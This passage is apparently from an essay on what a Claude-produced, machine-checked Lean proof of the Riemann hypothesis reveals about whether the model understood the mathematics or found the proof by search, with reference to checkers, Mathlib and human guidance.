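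The proof therefore can't have come from a table of existing proofs, since no such proof existed. This is stronger evidence than a hidden test, because nobody has to trust that the organizers kept the test secret. Luck doesn't explain the result either, since the checkers would have rejected a text that only looked like a proof.

The model could still have retrieved many of the proof's parts. The code builds on Mathlib, which people wrote, and Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results the code uses. Mathematicians also build on known theorems, so this doesn't make the proof less original. But the novelty lies in the new steps and in how the parts fit together, so only these are evidence that the model did more than retrieve stored material.

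The proof also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. As with Block's two-way radio, you can't tell from the words alone whose intelligence produced them. A checker can establish that a step is valid, but not whether the idea for it came from Alpöge, Claude or an exchange between them.

A valid proof also doesn't show how Claude found its share of the steps, because a checker can make even a poor guesser effective. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and each guess at a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Finding the proof would take about 10³⁰⁰ attempts if only complete proofs could be tested, but about 100,000 guesses if a checker could confirm each step separately. A program that proposes many steps and keeps those that pass could therefore find new proofs with little grasp of why they work. A commenter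 raised this kind of program as an objection to Harwood's test for lookup tables.

That calculation assumes that somebody has already divided the proof into the right 100 steps. A checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and infinitely many true statements won't. Something had to choose a promising route. Claude might have done so by adapting strategies from published proofs, by testing many routes and dropping those that failed, or by using internal representations of the mathematical objects, as the small addition networks use circles. It could also have combined all three. Any of these methods could have produced the same Lean files.

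The length of the code may be a clue to how it was produced. The original ran to 17 million lines, and five days later a shortened version of about 76,000 lines appeared that also passed Rubinstein's checks. A search that kept whatever passed the checker would be likely to produce that much excess, but so would a system that understood the argument and wrote it out in tedious detail.

Mathematicians don't yet have a clear account of why the proof works. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and was still unfinished. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove outright. A record of Claude's failed attempts would reveal more about how Claude produced the proof than the finished proof does. Thousands of rejected attempts at each step would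 suggest search. If most steps had passed the checker the first time, Claude must have worked out more of the proof before writing it down, and researchers would have to look inside the network to find out how.
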